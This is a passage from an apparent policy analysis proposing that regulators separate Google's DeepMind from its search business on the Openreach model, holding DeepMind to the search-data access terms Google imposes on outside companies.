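A milder version keeps one owner but requires the two parts to deal with each other as unrelated companies would. Britain did this with BT. Its network arm, Openreach, has had its own board and staff since it became a legally separate company, so that it would treat BT's rivals and BT's own retail business alike. The Commission could hold DeepMind to the existing terms for outside companies that ask for Google's search data, which require an application, an isolated system, yearly audits and no training of general-purpose models. Google couldn't easily call these terms unworkable, because it has demanded strict conditions for everyone else. The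 terms still wouldn't cover the search division's own models, and no regulator has proposed applying them to DeepMind.
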